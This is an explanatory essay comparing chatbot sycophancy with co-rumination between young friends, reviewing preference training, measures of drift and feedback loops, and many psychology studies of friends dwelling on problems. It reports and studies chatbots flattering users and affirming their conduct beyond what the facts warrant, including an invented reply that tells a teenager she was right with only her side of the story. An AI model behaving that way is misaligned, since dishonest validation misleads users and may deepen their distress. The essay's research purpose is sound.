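# Does Chatbot Sycophancy Build Up Like Co-Rumination Between Friends?

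## What sycophancy and co-rumination are, and why they are compared

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Co-rumination is excessive discussion of problems between two people, who rehash them, speculate about them, dwell on bad feelings and encourage each other to continue. Psychologists have studied it mostly in young friends, among whom it is associated with closer friendship and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The two are compared because of a hypothesis that a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user, over a long conversation or many weeks, affects the user somewhat as co-ruminating friends affect each other.

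In an invented example, fifteen-year-old Mia has quarrelled with her friend Hannah, who answered her last message with the single word "Fine." Mia tells another friend, Priya, who at first offers support, saying that she would be hurt too and that Mia could ask Hannah about it at school tomorrow. Then they start dwelling on the quarrel. Priya wants to see the message again, and they read it for the fourth time, wonder whether the full stop means that Hannah is angry, work out who else may have heard, and decide that Hannah will probably turn the whole group against Mia. They spend so long on this that they miss the film they had meant to watch.

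On another evening Mia types the same story to a chatbot. It first replies that anyone would feel hurt and that she could ask Hannah what she meant, which is support again. When Mia asks about the full stop, the chatbot dwells on it by listing five things it could mean, most of them hostile, and invites more dwelling by asking whether Hannah has behaved like this before. In the same reply, it assures Mia that she was right to expect an apology, although it has only her side of the story. This assurance is sycophancy, which can occur without dwelling, as when a chatbot affirms Mia's conduct in one line and moves on. Dwelling can also occur without sycophancy, since two friends can go over a quarrel for an hour while disagreeing about it.

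### Sycophancy and preference training

Early descriptions of sycophancy concerned opinions and facts. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from a 2021 warning by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, about models that would do anything to make people happy in the short term, to Sharma and colleagues' now popular definition of sycophancy as replies that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly as inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its automated grader labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on) and places the reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then uses both to decide whether the reply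 is a failure.

Quarrels rarely have a correct answer to check a reply against. For such cases, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, feelings or self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a false factual claim. A reply can flatter users while contradicting what they said. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the model answers that the user did not and that their actions make sense.

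Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that replies affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human answers did; Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as 49 percent. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had voted that they were. The models cleared the user in 51 percent of them. The human answers in these comparisons came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columns, which are public advice from strangers. Priya, talking to Mia in private, may well affirm Mia's actions much more often.

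*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, explains social sycophancy through "face", the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain around others. A model can protect a user's face with undue compliments, or by leaving a mistake uncorrected out of deference to the user's autonomy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise as the explicit form of the same tendency and acceptance of the user's framing as an implicit one. The implicit form probably matters more in Mia's case, because a reply that accepts her account of Hannah without comment affirms her even if it contains no praise.

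One likely source of sycophancy is preference training, in which developers adjust a chatbot towards replies that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict how people would score any new reply. The chatbot then generates replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to agree more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found this preference in one set of ratings, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found it weak across three sets and often largest where agreement was appropriate. In this simple form of training, each score applies to a single reply and doesn't reflect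 what a month of such replies does to a person.

### Three meanings of "cumulative"

The claim that sycophancy builds up can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Drift is a rise in a model's tendency to agree with the user as a conversation grows longer. Suppose a model sides with the user in 60 percent of the first ten turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) and in 80 percent of turns thirty to forty. This increase may not be drift, because the user's messages have also changed, and someone who has calmed down may deserve more agreement. To show drift, a tester has to send the model the same message early and late in the conversation. The tester also has to track what the conversation in between contains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that earlier conversation full of personal detail raised inappropriate agreement,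 while long, generic analytical text slightly lowered it, so length alone may have little effect.

Through accumulated exposure, the effects of sycophancy on a user can add up even if the model agrees as often in week eight as in week one. Evidence for this would be a steady rate of agreement in the chat logs, along with a gap in outcomes that widens each week between people randomly assigned to a more agreeable chatbot and those assigned to a less agreeable one. Random assignment matters because feeling bad may have led some people to use the chatbot heavily, rather than the other way round.

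In a feedback loop, the model's agreement changes the user, whose next messages then draw more agreement. Mia, assured that she was right, writes her next message with less doubt, which gives the model fewer openings to disagree. A loop can produce both a rising rate of agreement and a growing effect on the user, so the way to identify it is to break one of its links and see what stops. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) does this with a simulated user and chatbot that converse for 100 rounds. In one comparison, the user's later messages no longer reinforce the chatbot's effect on the user's belief. If the belief spirals less often in that condition, the loop was part of the cause. With real people, the nearest equivalent would be to compare a chatbot that can follow the user's lead with one whose rate of agreement the researchers hold fixed.

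Cheng and colleagues also describe a slower feedback loop, in which users' approval of agreeable replies becomes training data for later models. This would make each version more agreeable than the last for all users, a change that couldn't be seen in any single conversation.

The term "drift" has no settled meaning in this field. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses it for a whole process in which user and system adapt to each other and the user corrects and checks less. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) discusses "epistemic drift", a person's weakening confidence in shared reality. Neither usage implies that the model agrees more often than it did before.

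### Co-rumination among young friends

Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, came to the idea of co-rumination as a graduate student, while watching girls talk. She recalls in WTOP's *‘Co-rumination’ and Its Relationship to Depression* (2017) that the girls sometimes got stuck on a problem and "seemed close to each other but kind of sad, too". Psychologists did not expect this at the time, because girls tell their friends more than boys do and have closer friendships, which ought to protect them. Yet *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* (Tompkins, Hockett and colleagues, 2011) reports that by late adolescence girls are two to three times as likely as boys to experience depression.

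Research on self-disclosure, the telling of private things to another person, had found that it makes relationships closer. Separate research on rumination, which the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema described as a passive focus on one's low mood and its causes and consequences, had tied it to depression. Rose's 2002 paper joined the two by proposing that co-rumination is both self-disclosure and rumination out loud. The disclosure should bring friends closer, while the rumination should make them feel worse. Preddy (2010) notes in *Why does this always happen to us?* that self-disclosure can be brief and can concern career plans or politics, whereas co-rumination stays on problems and bad feelings. Co-rumination also differs from ruminating alone because it involves a partner who asks for more.

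To measure co-rumination, Rose wrote the Co-Rumination Questionnaire, which has 27 items about how a pupil usually talks with a close friend of the same gender. Pupils rate each item from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("really true"). *Problem Talk in Adolescence* lists the nine areas the items cover: how often the friends discuss problems; whether they do so instead of other activities; whether the friend encourages the pupil to talk, and the pupil the friend; whether they return to the same problem; whether they speculate about its causes, its consequences and the parts they don't understand; and whether they focus on negative feelings. One item is about trying to work out "every one of the bad things that might happen because of the problem". Another, reproduced in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008), includes the words "my friend always tries to get me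 to tell every detail".

Rose gave the questionnaire to 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, roughly eight to fifteen years old, along with measures of self-disclosure, rumination, friendship, depression and anxiety. Pupils who co-ruminated more reported closer and better friendships. They also had more internalizing symptoms (depression and anxiety). Girls co-ruminated more than boys, and the gap was wider among adolescents than among children. This difference statistically accounted for part of why girls had closer friendships and more symptoms than boys. But the link between co-rumination and closeness was stronger among boys, perhaps because such talk is less usual for them and so stands out.

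The most useful part of the paper for the chatbot question is Rose's attempt to separate co-rumination from self-disclosure and rumination. Co-rumination correlated at .61 with self-disclosure and at .46 with rumination, according to *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas in the Relation between Co-Rumination and Depression in Young Adults*. Rose entered these overlapping measures into regressions, which estimate one measure's link with an outcome while holding another constant. According to Preddy, self-disclosure then accounted for the link with friendship quality. Rumination accounted for the link with symptoms, and once it was held constant, co-rumination was associated with *fewer* symptoms. Rose suggested that what remains of co-rumination without the rumination is largely support-seeking.

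A reversal of sign between two correlated measures is fragile evidence, and two later studies of college students did not clearly replicate it. Among 345 undergraduates, Calmes and Roberts found that co-rumination with a closest friend no longer helped explain women's higher depression scores once they held rumination constant. In Preddy's own sample, the link between co-rumination and depression also disappeared when rumination was held constant. It is safer to conclude that the ruminative part of co-rumination accounts for its link to depressive symptoms, without also claiming that the rest of the talk is good for people.

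The pupils in Rose's 2002 study gave all their answers within a couple of weeks, so the data cannot show whether the co-rumination or the symptoms came first. Rose's group took up that question in a six-month study in 2007. The 2002 study also relied on pupils' own descriptions of both their friendships and their moods. When Tompkins and colleagues asked teachers as well as students, in a sample of 146 students at one high school, co-rumination was associated with the students' own reports of anxiety and depression but not with the teachers' reports. Teachers may miss quiet distress, and unhappy students may also remember more of their conversations as gloomy.

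### Four predictions about chatbots

People take this kind of talk to chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30 percent of teenagers reported turning to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Most of the questionnaire's nine areas also have an obvious counterpart in a chat. For example, a model can ask for more detail, speculate about causes and return to the same grievance on request. If a chatbot that keeps agreeing works like a co-ruminating friend, four things should follow.

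1. **Felt closeness rises.** Users should come to feel closer to the chatbot. The nearest available measure is felt understanding, that is, how far a person feels understood by a friend or a chatbot.
2. **Symptoms or distress rise.** The same users should report more depression, anxiety or upset than they would have without the agreeable chatbot.
3. **Each feeds further talk.** Closeness should bring users back, and distress should give them more to discuss. Rose describes a "snowball effect" of this kind among friends in *The Rehash Hangover*, an article on Oprah.com: talking leads to dwelling, dwelling to low mood, and low mood to more complaining.
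4. **The dwelling does the harm and the support does not.** Replies that rehash and speculate should go with worse outcomes, and replies that comfort or help to solve the problem should not.

Each of the first two predictions is weak on its own, because any pleasant product may make users feel closer to it, and heavy users may have been distressed before they began using the chatbot. The combination is distinctive. If users felt better understood and were also less distressed, the chatbot would look like ordinary support. If they were more distressed but felt no closer to it, something other than co-rumination would explain the distress.

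The fourth prediction matters most in practice because, if it is true, a developer who trained a model to be cold would remove the wrong thing. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* (Malamut and Andrews, 2026) supports the prediction among friends. The researchers asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discuss problems with, and how much they co-ruminate with each. Pupils who named more classmates had closer friendships and slightly fewer internalizing symptoms (standardized coefficients of 0.19 and −0.12). Pupils who co-ruminated more with the classmates they named also had closer friendships, but more symptoms (0.20 and 0.22). These associations are small and do not establish cause. In a second survey two to four weeks later, the link between naming more classmates and having fewer symptoms held only after the researchers controlled for age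 and gender.

The comparison is clearly imperfect in one respect, because co-rumination between friends is mutual. Calmes and Roberts found a correlation of .87 between talking about one's own problems and talking about the friend's, and Malamut and Andrews found more co-rumination between pupils who had named each other than where only one had named the other. A chatbot has no troubles of its own to share, which might make the closeness weaker. It also never gets tired of Hannah and never suggests watching the film, which might make the talk longer.

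Not all friends fit the average pattern. Malamut and Andrews note recent research in which some adolescents only benefit from co-rumination and others only suffer. *Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026), a theoretical paper in press at *Psychological Review*, argues that researchers should move beyond the "tradeoff hypothesis" and look at differences between people and settings. If chatbot users differ in the same way, a study could find no average change in distress even though some participants got better and others got worse.

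## Studies that followed young friends over months

Rose's 2002 survey could not show whether co-rumination makes young people unhappy or whether unhappy young people co-ruminate. To see which comes first, several teams of psychologists have since questioned the same pupils at least twice, over periods ranging from a few weeks to years. Their results help test the predictions that closeness and distress each lead to more talk, and that the harm comes from the dwelling rather than the support.

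### How a second questionnaire tests direction

Suppose that Mia and a classmate both score 12 on a depression questionnaire in September. Mia co-ruminates a great deal and the classmate hardly at all. In March Mia scores 15 and the classmate still scores 12. If heavy and light co-ruminators who start level tend to move apart like this across a large sample, then co-rumination in September predicts symptoms in March. Researchers do not need matched pairs to find this out. They fit an equation to everyone's scores:

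symptoms in March = constant + *s* × symptoms in September + *c* × co-rumination in September + error

The number *s* is usually large, because people who are unhappy in September tend to be unhappy in March. The important number here is *c*. If it is positive, pupils who co-ruminated more ended up with more symptoms than expected from their September scores. Researchers call this a relative increase, and it can occur even when a pupil's score falls over the winter, provided it falls less than other pupils' scores.

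Researchers test the reverse direction by checking whether symptoms in September predict co-rumination in March, with September's co-rumination held constant. If the relationship is positive in both directions, the data fit a feedback loop.

March's symptoms cannot have caused September's conversations, but other explanations remain. Perhaps Mia's parents began to separate in August, which gave her more to discuss with Priya in September but lowered her mood only in the winter. Questionnaires also measure mood imperfectly, so holding September's score constant does not fully hold September's mood constant, and the co-rumination score may reflect some of the remaining difference. Mia also fills in both questionnaires herself, so a bleak outlook could affect how she describes both her friendship and her mood. Randomly assigning friends to dwell on their troubles for half a year would address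 these problems, but it would be neither practical nor ethical.

### Rose's six-month study

Rose, Carlson and Waller published the first large test of this kind in 2007. They questioned 813 pupils, from third grade to ninth, twice, six months apart. Both girls and boys who co-ruminated more at the start reported a relative increase in the quality of their friendships. Co-rumination also predicted relative increases in symptoms of depression and anxiety among girls, but not among boys.

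Better friendships and more symptoms also predicted more co-rumination six months later. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007), a short digest of the paper, presents the girls' results as a cycle in which co-rumination brings closer friendship and more symptoms, and both lead to more co-rumination and then more symptoms again. This is the best early evidence for the snowball effect that Rose describes, but it is indirect. Two rounds of questionnaires can only estimate each step of the cycle over the same six months, and observing one step follow another takes at least three rounds.

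The difference between girls and boys is less certain than the study's size suggests. *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality* (Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues, 2017) cites four later studies in which the link between co-rumination and depressive symptoms was no stronger in girls than in boys.

If the result for girls is right, a parent or teacher could easily miss the problem, because a girl's friendship may seem to improve while her symptoms get worse. A company that judged its chatbot only by how well understood users feel could make the same mistake.

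### From talk to symptoms

Co-rumination could lead to symptoms by contributing to stressful events outside the conversation. The psychologist Constance Hammen coined the term "stress generation" for the idea that people prone to depression help cause some of the stressful events in their own lives. In *Corumination, interpersonal stress generation, and internalizing symptoms*, Hankin, Stone and Wright (2010) examined whether co-rumination contributes to such events among adolescents. In their study, 350 pupils in the sixth to tenth grades answered questionnaires four times, five weeks apart.

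The researchers sorted the stressful events pupils reported by whether other people were involved and whether the pupil had helped cause them. A quarrel involves others and usually stems partly from the pupil's own behaviour. A grandparent's illness involves others but isn't the pupil's doing, and a failed test need not involve anyone else. Co-rumination at the start predicted more events like quarrels, but not more of the other kinds. The additional quarrels and similar events accounted for part of the link between early co-rumination and later symptoms. For example, if Mia spends an evening deciding that Hannah will turn the whole group against her, she might go to school ready to snap at Hannah and end up in a real quarrel that upsets her.

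A tendency to answer gloomily can't easily explain this pattern on its own. Pupils who see everything darkly should also report more failed tests and family illnesses, and perhaps more bad behaviour of their own, but co-rumination predicted none of these. Gloom could still explain part of the pattern, because deciding whether a cool reply counts as a quarrel takes more interpretation than reporting an illness.

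Hankin and his co-authors also found a link in the reverse direction. Pupils who began with more symptoms and stress co-ruminated more later on. Their co-rumination then predicted more trouble with other people, which in turn predicted further symptoms. Four rounds of data let the researchers put these steps in order, so this is stronger evidence for a loop than the 2007 study offers. Neither sex nor age changed any of the links. If chatbots have a similar effect, some of the harm will appear in how users treat the people they have been complaining about, which a transcript will not record.

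*Co-Rumination Predicts the Onset of Depressive Disorders During Adolescence* (Stone, Hankin and colleagues, 2011) followed adolescents for two years and recorded when clinically significant episodes of depression began. Most of these studies instead measure depression with a questionnaire score, and a small rise in a score may reflect only a bad week. The study used survival analysis, a method from medical research that compares how long people go before an event, including people who never experience it. Adolescents who co-ruminated more at the start became depressed sooner. Co-rumination also predicted how severe the episodes were and how long they lasted, and it statistically accounted for at least part of the difference between girls and boys in time to onset.

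These results held when the researchers controlled for initial symptoms and for ruminating alone. In the student samples of Calmes and Roberts and of Preddy, by contrast, the link with depression disappeared once the researchers controlled for solitary rumination. Those students were older and reported on their present mood, and either difference might explain the disagreement. For now, it looks doubtful that solitary rumination accounts for all of the link between co-rumination and depression in adolescents.

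Symptoms may also pass from one friend to the other. Malamut and Andrews cite a 2012 study by Schwartz-Mette and Rose as evidence that an adolescent's co-rumination can lead to more internalizing symptoms in the best friend as well. To study this, researchers have to question both friends and test whether one's mood in, say, September predicts the other's in March, holding the other's September mood constant. They need this control because friends often choose each other for their similar temperaments, and so resemble each other from the outset. It cannot rule out the effects of shared misfortunes, such as a falling-out that upsets the whole group.

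This route has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, which has no low mood of its own to pass on. A chatbot could still reflect a user's gloom back to them by matching their tone and repeating their worst guesses, but that gloom would have started with the user, whereas Priya can pass her own sadness on to Mia. If contagion accounts for much of the harm between friends, dwelling on problems with a chatbot should do less harm.

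### Null results

Starr and Davila (2009), in *Clarifying co-rumination*, followed 83 girls in the seventh and eighth grades for a year. At the start of the study, girls who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms and better friendships, as in Rose's survey. But co-rumination did not predict any later change in depressive symptoms. That result counts equally against the views that co-rumination is harmful in itself and that it is a healthy way of seeking support.

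The average combined different results for girls with more and less romantic experience. Depressive symptoms rose among girls who co-ruminated and had more experience, while Starr told Reuters Health that co-rumination was associated with "slight decreases" among girls with less. Girls with boyfriends or crushes may have had harder problems to discuss, or more of them. The study had so few girls, though, that this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

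The sample was also too small to rule out a small effect. In later reviews, the correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms is about 0.13. If the true correlation is that small, a study of 83 people has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, and a four-in-five chance would require more than 450 people. Starr and Davila's null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on early adolescent girls but weak evidence against a small one.

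Co-rumination can also look protective. *Clarifying co-rumination* reports that girls who co-ruminated more had *less* social anxiety, once the analysis held depressive symptoms constant. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* followed 526 adolescents, assessing them three times, and found that social anxiety predicted later depressive symptoms less strongly among those who co-ruminated more with online friends. Online friends arguably resemble a chatbot more than classmates do, and a shy adolescent who doesn't have such conversations may not have any.

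### Comparing pupils with themselves

The usual follow-up equation has a weakness that larger samples do not fix. Suppose Mia has always talked about her problems more than most girls and has always been a little sadder than most. Neither tendency has to cause the other, since both could come from her temperament. In a sample with many girls like her, co-rumination in September can predict symptoms in March even if no girl's mood ever fell after her co-rumination rose. To avoid this, researchers measure each person repeatedly and compare her with her own average. They can then test whether Mia is sadder during or after the months when she co-ruminates more than she usually does.

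*More benefits than costs* (2026) makes this comparison with 510 Dutch adolescents, one group aged about 12 and another about 18, who answered questions four times. As in the older studies, those who generally co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms and better friendships. But when adolescents co-ruminated more than their own usual level, they reported a better friendship and no more depression. Co-rumination at one time also did not predict either outcome at the next. This is a more serious challenge than Starr and Davila's result, because the sample is six times as large and the method removes an explanation that the positive studies left open. It suggests that adolescents who co-ruminate a lot may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them sadder.

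*Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (DiGiovanni et al., 2021), an even larger study of the same type, had a different result. It used data from 1,504 adolescents surveyed seven times over four years. On average, when adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, they also had more anxiety and depressive symptoms and were closer to their friends. These were associations at the same point in time, so a bad month could have caused both the talk and the low mood. The two studies differ on whether co-rumination and mood change together within a person. Neither found that a rise in co-rumination came before a rise in depression, as it would have to if co-rumination caused depression.

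DiGiovanni's team also found large differences between individuals. Some adolescents experienced only the harms of co-rumination and others only the benefits, and those whose symptoms rose most with co-rumination tended to gain less closeness from it. This complicates the comparison with chatbots. Closeness and distress rising together is supposed to be the distinctive sign of co-rumination, but a group average can show both rising even when many members experienced only one of the two. Researchers who find both effects among chatbot users will need to check whether the same users show both.

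### Co-brooding and co-reflection

People may differ partly in what they do when they talk. Psychologists divide solitary rumination into brooding, which is passive and gloomy, and reflection, which is trying to understand. In 2014, Bastin and her co-authors proposed the same division for conversations between friends, using items from Rose's questionnaire as examples. Friends who co-brood dwell on bad feelings and possible disasters, for example by trying to work out every bad thing that might happen because of the problem. Friends who co-reflect try to understand a problem and its causes, for example by talking about all the reasons why it might have arisen. Mia and Priya were co-brooding when they decided that Hannah would turn everyone against Mia. Asking what Hannah might have been upset about that day would have been co-reflection.

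The 2014 study supported the distinction between co-brooding and co-reflection. Over three months, co-brooding predicted a relative increase in depressive symptoms and co-reflection predicted a relative decrease, after controlling for earlier symptoms and solitary rumination. Oddly, neither was linked to symptoms measured at the same time.

For their 2017 replication, Bastin and colleagues questioned pupils at 11 schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, twice, two months apart. They kept only the 313 who named the same best friend both times, so that each pupil's answers concerned a single friendship, and excluded 127 whose best friend had changed. The excluded pupils as a group had more depressive symptoms at the start, so the study may be least informative about the pupils at most risk.

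Among girls, co-brooding was associated with more symptoms at any one time (standardized coefficient 0.41) and co-reflection with fewer (−0.38). Among boys, both coefficients were close to zero. For both sexes, co-reflection was also associated with better friendships, based on the help, security, closeness and companionship that pupils reported. Co-brooding was not, and if anything it predicted slightly more conflict between the friends two months later, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

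Over the two months, neither style predicted a change in depressive symptoms for the sample as a whole. The two styles predicted later symptoms, with coefficients of 0.27 and −0.27, only when the researchers left out the control for earlier symptoms. Symptoms and friendship quality at the start explained 60 percent of the differences in symptoms two months later, and adding the two styles of talk explained no more.

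Among girls, a little of the effect remained. Co-reflection predicted fewer symptoms two months later (−0.17), and co-brooding predicted more (0.16, again just short of significance). Because most pupils have few symptoms and a handful have many, the researchers had put the scores on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the handful. With the original scores, the effects over time were not significant in girls either.

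The analysis also has trouble separating co-brooding from co-reflection, because the two scores correlate strongly. It compares pupils who co-brood more than their level of co-reflection would suggest with pupils who co-brood less, and these differences are small and easily distorted by measurement error. Rose's 2002 regressions had the same weakness. The fourth prediction, that the dwelling does the harm, therefore has fairly good support from measurements taken at a single time but much weaker support from measurements over time.

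Bastin and her co-authors suggest that a girl may carry on alone in the way she has learnt to talk with her friend, so that co-brooding about possible disasters becomes private brooding, which in turn lowers her mood. A girl used to co-reflection would learn a better habit. In a 2021 paper, Bastin, Luyckx, Raes and Bijttebier report on brooding as a mediator, or intermediate step, between co-rumination and depressive symptoms. Other survey data, from 1,502 adolescents questioned every six months, fit the proposed link between co-rumination and brooding. When they co-ruminated more than usual, they also ruminated more, and the association was positive for 97 percent of them. Both were measured at the same time, so the brooding may equally have prompted the talk. A chatbot could contribute to this process even if its behaviour never changed, because a user can pick up a habit of thought from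 a consistent partner.

### How large the association is

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a small average link between co-rumination and symptoms. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 66 studies with 27,794 participants and found a correlation of 0.128 (95 percent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.150). Lai, Ren and Tao (2018), in *A meta-analysis on Co-Rumination*, a Chinese review, found a correlation of 0.15 with internalizing problems, which fell to 0.08 once they controlled for solitary rumination. They found a much larger correlation, 0.42, with relationship quality. Spendelow, Simonds and Avery (2017) pooled 38 studies with 12,829 participants and found correlations between 0.14 and 0.26, after statistical correction, for four measures of internalizing problems.

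Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. This is about 1.6 percent for depressive symptoms (0.128 × 0.128) and about 18 percent for relationship quality (0.42 × 0.42). Part of that gap probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. A pupil who says that her friend always wants to hear every detail is already describing a close friendship, and a few pages later she rates how close it is.

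An association of 1.6 percent is too small for a co-rumination score to identify which pupils are depressed. If we know only that Mia co-ruminates more than the average pupil, the chance that her depressive symptoms are also above average is about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The chance that her friendship is better than average is about 64 percent.

The same figure can matter for a population. In a group of a million adolescents, 100,000 might have symptoms above some clinical threshold. Suppose co-rumination rose by one standard deviation in all million, roughly the step from an average pupil to one in the top sixth. If the whole correlation were causal and symptoms followed a bell curve, about 124,000 would then be above the threshold. A similar effect from chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would harm many people, though it would be invisible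 in almost any single case. But 124,000 is an upper figure, because the calculation assumes that the whole correlation is causal, and the pooled data don't justify that assumption.

The data are largely cross-sectional, meaning that each study measured talk and symptoms at the same time. Spendelow and his co-authors used only such data. Lai and colleagues also included follow-up studies and found no significant difference in the correlation between the two designs. This does not establish that talk affects later mood, because a correlation between talk now and mood later can be due entirely to mood now, as it was in the Flemish sample. The fall from 0.15 to 0.08 in the Chinese review also suggests that much of the association is due to rumination in general, with or without a friend.

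Neither the review by Dong and colleagues nor the one by Spendelow's team found that the association differed between girls and boys, which is a further reason to doubt that boys are immune. Girls do co-ruminate more, so they could still bear more of any harm. Dong and colleagues also found a weaker association in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults. If that is right, the research on schoolchildren might understate the risk for adult chatbot users. Newer evidence suggests otherwise, however. In a representative sample of adults, *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (2026) found that people who co-ruminated more were more anxious but no more depressed, were less lonely, and had better relationships.

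### Number of confidants

In the Finnish survey by Malamut and Andrews, pupils with more confidants had slightly fewer symptoms, but pupils who co-ruminated more with their confidants had more symptoms. Twenty-two percent of the pupils named no classmate they discussed problems with, and 56 percent named two or more. Those who named more tended to co-ruminate slightly less with each one (a correlation of −0.13), perhaps because discussing a problem with several people left less to go over with each.

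The link between having more confidants and having fewer symptoms remained when the researchers held the number of friends constant, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect having more friends. Unhappiness may still come first, if unhappy pupils withdraw and so confide in fewer people. The count also left out anyone outside the pupil's class, so a girl whose only confidante went to another school appeared to have none.

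The second questionnaire, two to four weeks later, allows a rough test of whether co-rumination leads to symptoms or symptoms lead to co-rumination. Co-rumination with confidants in the first round correlated at 0.18 with symptoms in the second. But it also correlated at 0.22 with symptoms in the first round, and symptoms in the two rounds correlated at 0.79. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.79 gives 0.17, so the persistence of existing symptoms accounts for nearly all of the later correlation. In the other direction, early symptoms correlated at 0.17 with later co-rumination, and the persistence of co-rumination accounts for about 0.13 of that. Neither had much time to change the other.

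## Observed conversations, experiments and diaries among friends and couples

The follow-up studies relied on pupils' own accounts of how they usually talk with a friend. These accounts reduce hundreds of evenings to one score and may partly reflect a low mood. Recording a conversation avoids both problems, because researchers can note what each friend says as she says it, but it doesn't show whether dwelling on a quarrel causes distress. Mia may dwell on her quarrel with Hannah because it was a bad one, which would upset her whether or not she talked about it. To test the effect of dwelling, researchers have to tell some pairs to dwell, let others talk as they like, and compare the two groups.

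### What keeps problem talk going

In *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships*, Rose and colleagues (2014) observed 314 pairs of adolescent friends discussing problems they were having outside the friendship. They coded what each friend said about a problem and how the other replied. In pairs who co-ruminated, friends tended to answer each other with "engaged" statements, such as questions or expressions of support, which drew out more talk about the problem. For example, if Mia says that Hannah ignored her at lunch and Priya asks who else was at the table, Priya is being a good listener, but her question also prolongs the conversation about the problem.

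A chatbot could therefore prolong this kind of talk without agreeing with anything. A sympathetic sentence and a follow-up question might be enough, and a test that measures only agreement would miss them.

The study also examined the parts of co-rumination separately. Talking about problems at length, rehashing them, speculating about them and encouraging each other to continue were all associated with better friendships, while dwelling on bad feelings was associated with internalizing symptoms. This supports the prediction that the harm comes from dwelling rather than from support. However, work on co-brooding and co-reflection classifies speculation about possible disasters as harmful. As in similar studies, the direction of causation is also unclear, since adolescents who are already depressed have more bad feelings to dwell on.

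Girls and boys differed in how they replied as well as in how much they talked. In *Girls' and Boys' Problem Talk*, Rose, Smith and colleagues (2016) also analysed 314 pairs of friends, aged about 13 or 16, and found that girls responded to a friend's problems in a more positive and engaged way than boys did. These replies may explain some of the gap between girls and boys in co-rumination. If so, a boy talking to a chatbot that replies as Priya does might co-ruminate more than he would with his friends.

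### Telling friends to co-ruminate

*The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination* (Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment to manipulate co-rumination directly. The researchers recruited 172 pairs of close friends at a university in the American Midwest, mostly women and on average 19 years old. Each student wrote down two current problems that did not involve the friend and rated their severity. In each pair, the researchers randomly picked one friend to be the discloser, who talked about the more severe of their own two problems while the other friend listened and responded.

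The researchers told 90 of the pairs to stay on topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dig into negative feelings. They told the other 82 to talk as they naturally would. Each friend spent three minutes alone gathering their thoughts, and then the pair were filmed talking in person for eight minutes.

This comparison is demanding because friends left to themselves also co-ruminate. Even so, students told to co-ruminate rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of co-ruminating, and assistants who watched the videos without knowing the instructions also saw more of it. The assistants agreed almost perfectly on whether a pair stayed on topic (0.96, where 1 is full agreement) but much less on how thoroughly the friends went over the problem again (0.59). Rehashing is likely to be similarly hard to detect in chat logs.

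Pairs told to co-ruminate found the conversation more stressful and upsetting, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.9 for natural talk. The gap is about half a standard deviation, a fair size for a difference in instructions, but both averages are near the calm end of the scale. Students told to co-ruminate also reported more rumination during the talk (3.4 against 3.1), but this is weaker evidence because one of the four questions was whether they kept going over the same thing, which they had been told to do. The stress result is harder to dismiss, although students told to dig into negative feelings might well guess what the experimenters expected to hear.

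The experiment measured closeness by having the students rate afterwards how understood and cared for they felt by their friend, which is close to the measure of felt understanding this subject needs. Surprisingly, listeners felt more understood when the pair had co-ruminated, but disclosers did not. Disclosers gave their friends high ratings in both conditions, and the average across all students was 6.3 out of 7, so the scale may have had no room to show an increase.

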